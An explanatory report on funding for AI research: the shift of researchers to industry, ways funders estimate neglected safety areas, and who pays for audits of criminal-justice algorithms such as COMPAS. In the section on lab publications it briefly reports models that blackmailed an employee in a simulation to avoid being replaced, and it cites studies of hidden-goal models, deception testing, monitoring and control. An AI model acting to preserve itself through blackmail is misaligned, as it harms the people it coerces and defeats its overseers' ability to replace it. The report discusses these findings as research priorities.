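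*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the terms that papers use and finds that computer science papers have continued to grow more alike as the field concentrates on deep learning and generative AI. Physics and mathematics stayed as varied as before, while health and life sciences became less varied, especially after 2022. Much of the similarity between papers comes from their format rather than their subject, so the researchers repeated the comparison after removing 105 stock phrases.

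Deep learning is a good example of why unpopular topics can be worth studying. Researchers had many of its main ideas by the 1980s, but the methods became practical on a large scale only in the 2010s, with bigger datasets and chips originally designed for video games. A few groups had kept working on neural networks during years when most of the field thought they were a dead end.

Some researchers think the field is now repeating that mistake with language models. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that concentrating on these models narrows the search for better designs. One reason it gives is that errors pile up when the models work on long tasks. That reason looks weaker now that they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

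The concentration also has an advantage for safety. Because leading AI systems share a design, a method that works on language models can be useful for almost all of them. But a flaw in that design could affect them all at once.

### Researchers who leave universities

Companies have been hiring AI researchers away from universities for two decades. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, measured these moves and studied their causes and possible consequences. The group's later paper, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, finds that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions are the most likely to leave, and that their research afterwards tends to be less novel and less influential. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* gives a 2025 estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers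 were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers ten years into their careers with average citations.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publications to US Census Bureau records for 42,000 AI researchers. According to Fettig's summary of the study, 68% of them worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Pay for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while top university pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000. After a permanent move to industry, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year on average and filed several times as many patents.

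*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) finds a similar shift toward top technology companies among 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. Most of these figures cover the years before ChatGPT, so they show that the trend was well under way before the present boom, but not how much the boom has added to it.

Safety research doesn't necessarily suffer when a researcher moves to industry. Someone who studies how models deceive people may learn more inside a company's lab, with access to its newest model and thousands of chips, than at a university that has neither. The public loses when that person stops publishing, or drops a topic the new employer has no use for and nobody else takes it up.

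*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and should specialize in judging, reproducing and challenging research. Companies have little reason to pay for this work, but they often want to hire the people who could do it well.

### What hot markets make possible

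During booms, investors also fund ideas that cautious investors would turn down. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compared start-ups that got their first venture capital in busy markets with those that got it in quiet ones. The companies from busy markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reached the stock market were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents and more citations to those patents. The pattern held even for the most experienced investors, which suggests that investors were taking bigger risks rather than just getting careless. When money is plentiful, an investor can pay for a cheap first test of a strange idea and expect someone else to fund the next stage if it works.

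Some of that money has gone to safety. Investors funded Anthropic, and by March 2025 its safety papers had far more citations than those of any university in the Strauss study. Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build very capable AI safely, raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had a product. Irregular, which tests AI models for security weaknesses, raised $80 million in 2025.

A boom can widen the range of research in some directions while narrowing it in others. Venture capitalists will fund an unusual idea if success would be very profitable, as with a security test that labs will buy, but they probably won't fund a study of whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier, however novel it is.

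### Research money after earlier booms

AI has been through at least two periods, known as AI winters, when enthusiasm and funding collapsed. The first came in the 1970s, when governments, which had paid for most of the research, cut their funding. In 1966 a US government committee had reported that translation by computer was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as translation by people, and federal funding for it largely ended. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very critical report on AI research, and Britain then cut its support at all but a few universities. The US military's research agency, DARPA, also ended some large AI projects around that time as Congress pressed it to fund work with a direct military use.

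Private and public funding for AI rose together in the 1980s. Companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and special computers to run them. Japan, Britain and the United States all started large national programs. The market for the special computers collapsed in 1987, after ordinary machines became good enough to replace them, and many AI companies failed over the next few years. DARPA sharply cut its AI spending at about the same time. Public funders mostly cut back when private funders did, although they could have used the slump to hire good researchers cheaply.

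Hardly anyone worked on AI safety in those years, so the winters are evidence about how funders behave, not about what happens to safety research. The present boom is also different because today's AI products have far more users and revenue than expert systems did. Still, a company that has to cut costs will probably protect the research that brings in sales, and public money may not make up for cuts to other research. Charitable money might not either, because much of it now depends on the share prices of AI companies.

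## How do funders work out which areas are neglected?

Nobody publishes a full account of what companies, universities and charities spend on each area of AI safety. Funders who want to support the research that companies leave out therefore estimate the gaps from evidence such as published papers, experts' opinions and the applications they receive.

### Multiplying three numbers

Foundations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good, usually compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. People often use these words loosely, but they can also stand for exact quantities whose product is the value of an extra dollar:

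(good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in funding) × (% increase in funding ÷ extra dollars) = good done ÷ extra dollars

The first bracket is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. The percentages cancel out, so the formula is true by definition. It helps only if the three parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

Suppose a foundation can give $1 million either to research on making chatbots more accurate or to research on preventing accidents between AI agents that belong to different companies. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

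| | Chatbot accuracy | Accidents between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Current budget | $100 million | $5 million |
| Value of solving 1% of the problem | $100 million | $40 million |
| Share of the problem solved by a 1% budget increase | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Budget increase from an extra $1 million | 1% | 20% |
| Value of the extra $1 million | $5 million | $40 million |

The $1 million does more good in the agent research, even though solving that problem is worth less than half as much, because it makes a much bigger difference to a small budget.

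But an area may be small because good researchers looked at it and gave up. If a 1% budget increase solved only 0.005% of the agent problem, the grant would be worth $4 million, and accuracy research would be the better choice.

Agent foundations may be one such area. This branch of theory tries to define ideas such as "agent" and "goal" precisely enough to design safe AI around them. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated it the most neglected of ten research areas and estimated that about half of the world's progress on it came from one small nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that the institute has since moved away from the subject because it doubted that the work would produce significant results in time. The area probably looks more neglected now than in 2020, but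 the institute's doubts should put some funders off.

People who use the formula often treat tractability as fixed, so they assume that doubling a budget from $5 million to $10 million buys as much progress as doubling it from $50 million to $100 million. This assumption is reasonable for a field with many small projects, because funders tend to pay for the best ones first. It fails for projects that produce nothing until they are fully funded, like the five labs' $10 million safety method. If the area has $4 million, the method will produce nothing until funders add the other $6 million.

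The budget in the formula also has to include money from every source, and companies rarely say what they spend on a topic.

### Counting what the labs publish

Papers are easier to count than budgets. Delaney and colleagues, at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large online archive, where they looked for certain words in the titles of papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 papers and put each one under the topic that fitted best:

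| Topic | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Help people guide a model's training, even on tasks they can't easily judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into ideas people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
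| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to gain resources or control | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make a model report what it has actually learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build AI in new ways that make it easier to prove safe | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build a model with a known fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it | 1 |
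| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems dealing with one another | 0 |
| Control | Keep a model from doing harm even if it wants to | 0 |

Of the papers, 39% were about human feedback and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so their high count may reflect one company's interests.

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on all three, since it makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Multi-agent safety does worse, because when several companies' systems cause a failure together, people can't easily tell which company to blame, so each one has less to lose. In one such failure, in 2010, interacting trading programs helped temporarily wipe roughly $1 trillion off the US stock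 market.

They predicted that companies would keep doing little on multi-agent safety, safety by design or model organisms. Safety by design might take many years and would require moving away from the deep learning that today's products depend on. Model organisms could hurt a company in court, because a developer that has shown how its product might be unsafe is more likely to be found negligent if something goes wrong. Four other small topics looked likely to grow: control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

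### What the labs published next

The prediction about model organisms was wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both studied them despite the legal and reputational risks. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to identify it, which three did. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that training a model to give bad advice on one narrow subject, such as car repair, could make it behave badly on unrelated ones.

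One likely reason for the mistake is that Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the companies' values out of the analysis. They thought commercial pressure might come to outweigh those values, and that nobody could say which topics the values would favor. They did note that Anthropic had pioneered model organisms and might keep working on them anyway.

They did better on control and power-seeking. Google DeepMind endorsed control in its 2025 safety plan. That year, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated office and found that some would blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced.

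Multi-agent safety now receives some attention too. Late in 2025, Google DeepMind researchers argued that very capable AI might first appear as a network of cooperating agents and that safety work should prepare for this. A few papers aren't enough to show that the topic has become a large part of the labs' work.

Safety by design still gets most of its support from outside the leading labs. Delaney and colleagues point out that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a program on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. A funder who relied on the labs' two papers would have missed that program.

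Secrecy also affects this count, especially for robustness, because publishing a defense can help attackers get around it. The search missed some published work too. For example, it missed a paper on DeepMind's test of how well AI agents cooperate because the title, "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the search words.

A topic can also need outside funding even when companies already do a lot of research on it. A lab that writes its own safety test has a reason to make it easy to pass, and so may a contractor that wants more business from the lab. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and charities support safety evaluations however much companies spend on them. A count of nine papers out of 80 can't show whether the tests in them were strict enough.

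### Surveying the experts

The same think tank later helped run a survey on which research is worth funding. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 technical topics in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so. About half worked at universities, and most of the others at companies or nonprofits.

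Respondents said how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with two statements about each topic. The statement on importance was that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a topic's "promise", which can't exceed 25. These were the top six:

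| Topic | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
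| Testing models' hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding abilities that a model hides or nobody has measured | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The order at the top depends on very few people. Only three rated the importance of the top-ranked topic, and it would have fallen to third place if one of them had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree". The sixth-place result is more reliable, since 16 people rated that topic and gave similar answers. Respondents also chose which categories to rate, and many had written papers in those categories, which may well have made them more inclined to believe that the work is important and that $10 million would help.

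Multiplying the scores makes them look more exact than they are. "Agree" counts as 4 and "disagree" as 2, but a person who agrees that one topic matters and disagrees that another does isn't estimating that the first matters twice as much. A promise score of 20 therefore doesn't mean a dollar does twice as much good as it would at a score of 10.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask how much money each topic already had. Their tractability question partly covers this, because respondents who knew that a topic had all the money it could use should have said that more would achieve little. But many respondents probably didn't know the budgets. The report calls tests for dangerous abilities undercapitalized. Its direct survey evidence is that five of the 31 people who favored such tests wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top researchers.

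All six multi-agent topics finished in the top 18, and four to seven people rated each one. The topics include testing whether agents cooperate, protecting groups of agents from attack, and detecting agents that secretly work together. This is some of the better evidence for a gap, because the experts gave high ratings to a subject the three labs had published almost nothing about.

Experts disagreed more about safety by design, which is research on AI systems whose safety can be formally verified, than about any other topic. Twelve people rated it, and it averaged 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability. Averages like these can hide a split between people who think the research is essential and people who think it is hopeless. A foundation willing to take risks might reasonably fund it anyway, but a government agency that needs its reviewers to agree probably won't.

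### Security engineering and the $10 million question

Several security topics scored high on importance and low on tractability. Many of them concern a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Controlling access to the weights, for example by requiring several people to approve each request, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Checking that nobody has tampered with the hardware and software behind a model scored 4.57 and 3.00. Confidential computing, which protects data and weights even while a computer is using them, scored 4.57 and 3.43.

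A low score here may reflect the size of the grant more than the research itself. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger, multi-year programs and suggest that governments fund them. Ten million dollars might fund a good team of software testers for two years, but it will cover little of the cost of new chips and a secure data center.

The survey doesn't establish that security engineering is neglected. A lab whose model weights leak to a competitor could lose a product worth billions of dollars, so it has a strong reason to protect them itself. The public may still want more protection than the lab will pay for, because a stolen model could help someone attack people who aren't the lab's customers. A funder can't measure that gap without knowing what labs already spend on security, which the survey didn't cover.

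### Topics that nobody rated

The ranking contains no research on auditing AI systems, fairness or privacy, partly because of how it defines importance. A faulty risk score could wrongly keep thousands of defendants in jail without killing 100 people or costing $10 billion. O'Brien and colleagues also surveyed only technical work, leaving out research on policy and on how institutions use AI, which covers much of what an auditor of court software would study.

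Even so, their list included technical topics in these areas, such as tools for auditing models and ways to measure bias. O'Brien and colleagues dropped any topic with two or fewer ratings for importance or tractability, which removed all 15 topics on fairness, accountability and privacy. They think the many machine learning academics among the respondents may have favored topics popular in their field. These areas are missing from the ranking because too few people rated them, not because they ranked last.

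### Forecasting neglect

Grants are slow to produce results. A student who starts a PhD on a foundation's money in 2026 may finish in 2031, so the foundation should consider how crowded the field will be by then. Critch's 2020 neglect scores, on which 10 means extremely neglected, are useful for this because they include a forecast for 2030.

| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
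| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Critch expected interpretability to attract money because companies would need to understand their own systems to develop products faster. He thought fairness had received too little attention in 2015 but had since become popular and would keep growing. Accountability research, which tries to make people and institutions answerable for what their AI does, had very little technical work at its core, and he expected only a partial improvement.

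The last row describes multi-agent reinforcement learning, which is different from multi-agent safety, so it doesn't contradict the evidence on the latter. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains groups of AI systems to perform tasks together or against each other. Critch thought companies would want it for running fleets of machines, but he doubted that most of this work would make those fleets less dangerous. Multi-agent AI could therefore be a crowded field even if few people study its dangers. A funder who counted every paper with "multi-agent" in the title would probably conclude that the safety problem had plenty of researchers.

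Critch called his neglect scores entirely subjective. They combine how small a field is with how large he would like it to be. For example, he gave human-robot interaction a 4 for 2020, but said he would have given it a 3 based on size alone. He was also interested mainly in preventing human extinction. Fairness research gets a low neglect score even though Critch thought very little of it was aimed at protecting society as a whole.

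His reasons may be more useful to a funder than his numbers. He argued that computer scientists should anticipate what governments will want to require of AI in 10 to 30 years and start work on it now. Companies can say a rule is impossible to follow if the method for meeting it is ten years away, but they will find that harder if the method already exists. This gives funders a reason to support research before there is any commercial or legal demand for it.

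### Asking on behalf of the government

Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that studies innovation policy, made a similar argument to Congress in October 2023. According to Watney (2023), in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, the standards a government can set depend on what is technically possible. He started from the ways in which markets fail and named four priorities for federal money:

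- Interpretability, because companies put more effort into finding commercial uses for models than into understanding how they make decisions. Watney suggested an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project.
- Defensive cybersecurity, because better tools could protect models from theft and protect hospitals and power grids from attacks that use AI. Anthropic's chief executive had said that year that a government determined to steal the company's weights would succeed.
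- Benchmarks and evaluations, because companies can choose the tests that make their models look best.
- Privacy-preserving machine learning, because hospitals and banks hold sensitive data that could train useful models.

Starting from market failure can reveal a gap before anyone has collected data on it. But Watney gave few figures on how much funding each area already received. One exception was OpenAI's $1 million cybersecurity grant program, which he considered far too small to influence the field. He also made interpretability a priority when it was the second most common topic in the three labs' safety papers. The theory alone can't show whether interpretability was short of money despite its popularity.

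In April 2025 the National Science Foundation published its *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2025), which asked the public for ideas for a federal plan to replace the Biden administration's plan for AI research. The new plan was to focus particularly on "areas that industry is unlikely to address" over the next three to five years. Anyone could send up to ten pages by May 29.

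The notice gave the standard economic argument for public research. Its examples included new kinds of AI hardware, basic mathematics, scientific discovery, standards, security and reliability. It didn't mention interpretability, privacy or audits, though it said many other areas could be relevant. It also made American dominance in AI a main purpose of the plan, a different goal from reducing harm.

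One of the published replies to the government's consultation, ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2025), recommended making "unlocking AI" the main goal of federal research and giving priority to studies that connect a system's technical design to how well it performs. This advice is more about what research should achieve than about which areas companies neglect. Open consultations also attract organizations with something to gain. A university that asks for money for its own specialty may be right that the area is neglected, but its request is weak evidence of that.

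In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* promised to publish the new research plan. It also called for investment in interpretability, control and robustness because, as CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* explains, unpredictable AI is hard to use in national security.

The research plan still seems to be unpublished. At the end of October 2026, 17 months after the consultation closed, it wasn't among the latest releases on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's website. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the office still owed an AI plan, though that may be a different plan.

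The White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* in August 2026, concentrating on military strength, homeland defense and other security goals. According to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*, the strategy tells agencies to "complement rather than compete with private sector investment" and to carry more of the cost where companies have less reason to invest. Its AI priorities include multi-agent systems and AI security, which fits that advice, but also foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies already spend enormous sums. The list therefore shows which technologies the government considers important, whether or not they lack money.

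### Projects that nobody applies to do

A funder can also list the projects it thinks the world needs, offer to pay for them and see which ones attract no good proposals. O'Brien and colleagues describe how Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, did the first part of this by inviting proposals on 21 safety topics and saying it wanted to spend $40 million. The topics included whether models fake good behavior during training and whether they can hide dangerous abilities.

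Suppose the foundation receives 60 strong proposals on one topic on such a list and can afford to fund 20, but receives only two weak proposals on another. The first topic is short of money, while the second is short of people or ideas, so doubling the second topic's budget would probably just pay for weaker work. A grantmaker can see this difference in the applications, but it would be hard to see from paper counts and importance ratings.

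Funders can also use contests to find willing researchers. Only two of the 80 lab papers in Delaney and colleagues' count dealt with unlearning, but more than 1,000 teams entered a Google DeepMind competition for new unlearning techniques. This suggests that a funder could find people to hire, though many entrants may have been students trying it for a few weekends, so it's unclear how many would make a career of it.

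A funder may receive no applications in an area for several reasons. Researchers may not have heard about the grant, or companies may pay them five times as much. Some projects need data that only a company has, such as chat logs, so a foundation may get no proposals even if many people want to do the work. To find out the reason, the funder would have to ask some of the people who didn't apply.

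This approach also misses gaps that nobody thought to list. O'Brien and colleagues started with 105 topics after consulting about 15 experts, and their respondents still suggested 16 more. Grantmakers usually keep rejected applications private, so outsiders can't check a funder's claim that it received no good applications.

### Where the methods agree

The case for multi-agent safety is the strongest of the three that come up most often in this evidence. But the paper count and the survey behind it are not fully independent, because both came from the same think tank, and only a handful of people rated each multi-agent topic. The survey and Watney both support security engineering, but neither measured what labs spend on it. Labs publish little on safety by design, and experts disagree about whether more money would help.

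Audits and privacy are harder to judge because the paper count didn't cover them and the survey got too few answers. To find out whether they lack money, funders would need to look at who pays for them now.

| Area | Lab papers, 2022–24 (of 80) | Expert survey, 2025 | Critch's neglect score, 2020 and 2030 | US government priorities and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | 0, expected to stay low | All six topics in the top 18 | Not scored separately | 2026 strategy lists multi-agent systems |
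| Safety by design | 2, expected to stay low | Wide disagreement | 8 and 7 for agent foundations | Not named as a priority |
| Security engineering | Not counted | Important, but $10 million is too little | Not scored | Watney; 2026 strategy |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9, but outsiders should fund them anyway | Three of the top five topics | Not scored | Watney, for evaluations generally |
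| Model organisms | 1, expected to stay low but grew | 22nd of 76 | Not scored | Not named as a priority |
| Interpretability | 19 | Between 13th and 60th, depending on the topic | 6 and 2 | Watney; 2025 Action Plan |
| Audits and accountability | Not counted | Too few ratings | 7 and 5 | Not named as a priority |
| Privacy-preserving methods | Not counted | Too few ratings | Not scored | Watney |

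## Who pays for audits of algorithms in criminal justice?

In 2016, ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom that relies mainly on donations, published the best-known audit of a criminal-justice algorithm. ProPublica tested COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, now called equivant, sold COMPAS to courts, jails and probation offices.

Little research had examined risk scores in criminal justice when ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The article describes a 2013 review of 19 risk tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh. For most of the tools, they found only one or two American studies of accuracy, and the tools' own developers had written many of these. Desmarais couldn't find a substantial set of US studies on racial bias. Eric Holder, as attorney general, had asked the US Sentencing Commission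 to study bias in the scores, but the commission wasn't doing so when the article came out.

### How ProPublica tested COMPAS

An auditor needs records of what the algorithm predicted. ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial, partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office handed over the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and ProPublica kept only the scores of the 11,757 assessed before trial. If an agency won't release its scores, an auditor has to reconstruct them from the defendants' answers, which requires the formula.

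The auditor then has to find out what the defendants did next. ProPublica downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. It checked 400 random cases and found errors in just under 4% of them. It counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, but excluded traffic tickets and missed court dates.

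With both sets of records in hand, ProPublica compared the errors. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a flag. These are the results for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| False positive rate: share flagged among people who didn't reoffend | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
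| False negative rate: share not flagged among people who did reoffend | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Share who reoffended among people with a flag | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as likely to reoffend. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants not to be flagged.

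The score also wasn't very accurate for anyone. In ProPublica's comparison of pairs of defendants, COMPAS ranked their risk correctly about 64% of the time, with almost no difference between Black and white defendants. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Northpointe's own study of COMPAS had cited 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

### How both sides could be right

Northpointe analyzed the same data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was biased. It argued that a flag meant the same thing for both groups because flagged Black and white defendants reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica's figures of 63% and 59% are consistent with that.

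The two sides were measuring different things. ProPublica looked at people who didn't reoffend and counted how many had a flag, while Northpointe looked at people with a flag and counted how many reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an equation connects the two:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups reoffend at different rates but have the same false negative rate and the same positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend), their false positive rates must differ.

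Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, a score flags 60% of those who reoffend, a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. Half of group A reoffends, but only 30% of group B does.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 300 | 180 |
| People with a flag who don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
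| All people who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

At a PPV of 60%, there are two false alarms for every three correct flags. Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more correct flags and therefore more false alarms. It also has fewer people who don't reoffend, so those false alarms are spread over a smaller number of people. As a result, someone who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group, even though a flagged person has the same 60% chance of reoffending in both.

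No adjustment removes this problem while the groups' reoffending rates differ, unless the score produces no false positives. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 17% while keeping PPV at 60%, the score would have to miss 74% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 40% of group B's. Alternatively, the company could let PPV differ between the groups. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance in COMPAS when counting only higher scores as flags, as some critics thought ProPublica should have done.

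The equation doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests, and police may arrest one group more often than another for the same behavior. In that case, the difference in actual reoffending is smaller than the measured 51% against 39%, and some of the score's correct predictions are predictions of where police will make arrests. An audit that uses only arrest records can't separate differences in reoffending from differences in policing.

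ProPublica published its data, so other researchers could check and extend its work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had meant to drop everyone it had followed for less than two years but had kept those who reoffended. This mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It hardly affects the false positive rates, which depend only on people who didn't reoffend, so the audit's best-known finding still holds. However, flagged defendants were less likely to reoffend than the published figures suggest. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to test how COMPAS treated Hispanic defendants. ProPublica's donors paid to collect the data once, and everyone else used it for free, so the audit was a public good in the economic sense.

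### Does the score change what judges do?

A wrong score harms a defendant only if it affects a decision. Chouldechova worked out the effect for a court that follows the score mechanically. Suppose a county jails everyone flagged as high risk for 30 days and releases everyone else. At the error rates ProPublica reported, a Black defendant who wasn't going to reoffend would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail, and a white one would spend 7.

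Judges can ignore a risk score, and ProPublica didn't test whether those in Broward County did. Testing this requires comparing similar cases with and without the score. Harvard researchers did so in Dane County, Wisconsin, by randomly choosing whether a judge saw a defendant's score before deciding on release. Seeing the score made little difference to the judge's decisions on average. The trial used a different tool and covered only one county, so judges elsewhere may rely on scores more. But the result suggests that an audit of errors alone could overstate how many people a bad score hurts, and that a good score might achieve little.

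A trial like this needs the court's cooperation and takes years, because researchers have to wait to see who reoffends. ProPublica's approach needed only records the county already had. A funder with a small budget can therefore pay for several studies of errors but perhaps only part of one trial.

### Why private money is scarce

Northpointe stood to lose customers from an unfavorable audit. A favorable one might have helped sales, but a careful buyer would trust it less if Northpointe had paid for it.

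The agencies that buy these tools don't bear most of the harm. According to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), police arrested Alvi Choudhury at home in Southampton, England, after facial recognition software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he said he had never visited. The force wasted some officers' time, a smaller harm than Choudhury's arrest.

Officials have more to fear from missing a reoffender than from flagging someone by mistake. If a county releases a defendant who then kills someone, voters will hear about it, but they rarely hear about a harmless person who spent a month in jail. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. An agency that accepts these estimates will probably look harder for reoffenders the tool missed than for people it wrongly flagged.

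The people harmed by these algorithms usually can't pay for an audit. Many defendants can't even afford a lawyer. A rich defendant would still get little of the benefit, because the results would mostly help people the algorithm scores later, and the defendant's own case might end before the audit did.

Secrecy raises the cost further. COMPAS used the answers to 137 questions, and ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe explained the basics of its formula but did not disclose the exact calculations. ProPublica could still count errors, because that takes only the scores and the outcomes. But without the calculations, it is hard to find out which questions cause a gap between groups, or for a defendant to check a score for mistakes. Models simple enough for people to read would make both tasks easier.

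Access to records may therefore matter more to an outside auditor than access to code. ProPublica succeeded in a state where the public has strong rights to see government records. Without those rights, the same audit would have been much harder, however much money the newsroom had.

### What governments and foundations pay for

The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, offered $2.5 million in grants in January 2025 under *NIJ FY25 Research and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Criminal Justice Purposes*. In May 2026 it posted a call with the same title and amount, but with projects due to start in January 2027 instead of January 2026 (National Institute of Justice, 2026). Both calls relied on the 2025 federal budget, so they probably offered the same $2.5 million twice, not $5 million in total.

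The institute didn't set the number of awards. If it funded three projects for the full five years, each team would get about $167,000 a year, which might pay for one researcher and some expenses. Audits also have to compete with the call's other topics, which include whether AI counseling helps prisoners, how to detect fake sexual images, and how well AI writes police reports from body-camera recordings.

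The institute changed its aims between the two calls. In 2025 it wanted to improve the "fairness, accuracy, and effectiveness" of criminal justice and gave priority to research that promoted transparency, accountability and civil rights. In 2026 it replaced fairness with "lawful decision-making" and dropped that priority, along with suggested studies of community trust and of how surveillance affects behavior. It added a question about which police duties AI could best improve. It still asks for ways to verify that AI works as intended and for tests of facial recognition in real conditions. A researcher could still propose an audit like ProPublica's, but would have less reason to expect reviewers to favor it.

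In April 2025 the Justice Department canceled more than 360 grants, originally worth about $800 million, many of them for preventing violence and helping crime victims. It is unclear whether any of these grants paid for audits of algorithms. The institute's AI call was delayed by a year, for reasons that aren't public.

Foundations have paid for some of the most useful evidence. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of John and Laura Arnold, funded the development of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score with a published formula that many American courts use before trial. It also supported outside research on the score, including the Harvard trial in Dane County. This was generous for the field, since most makers of risk scores have never paid for a randomized trial. But a foundation that pays for a tool has some of the same interest in favorable results as a company that sells one, and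 it is less likely to pay for audits of every rival product.

Other nonprofit money goes to guidance. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, set up a task force on AI in June 2025. It has since published a framework to help officials decide whether to use a tool, and a guide, written by the research institute RAND, to the kinds of AI in use. The guide, *AI Taxonomy* (2026), found little comprehensive data on how many agencies use AI, and concluded that adoption had probably outpaced shared standards for evaluating it. RAND's summary of the guide, *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), adds that officials often discuss very different tools as if they were a single technology. This work could help agencies ask better questions, but it doesn't replace testing the tools.

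### Britain's police AI center

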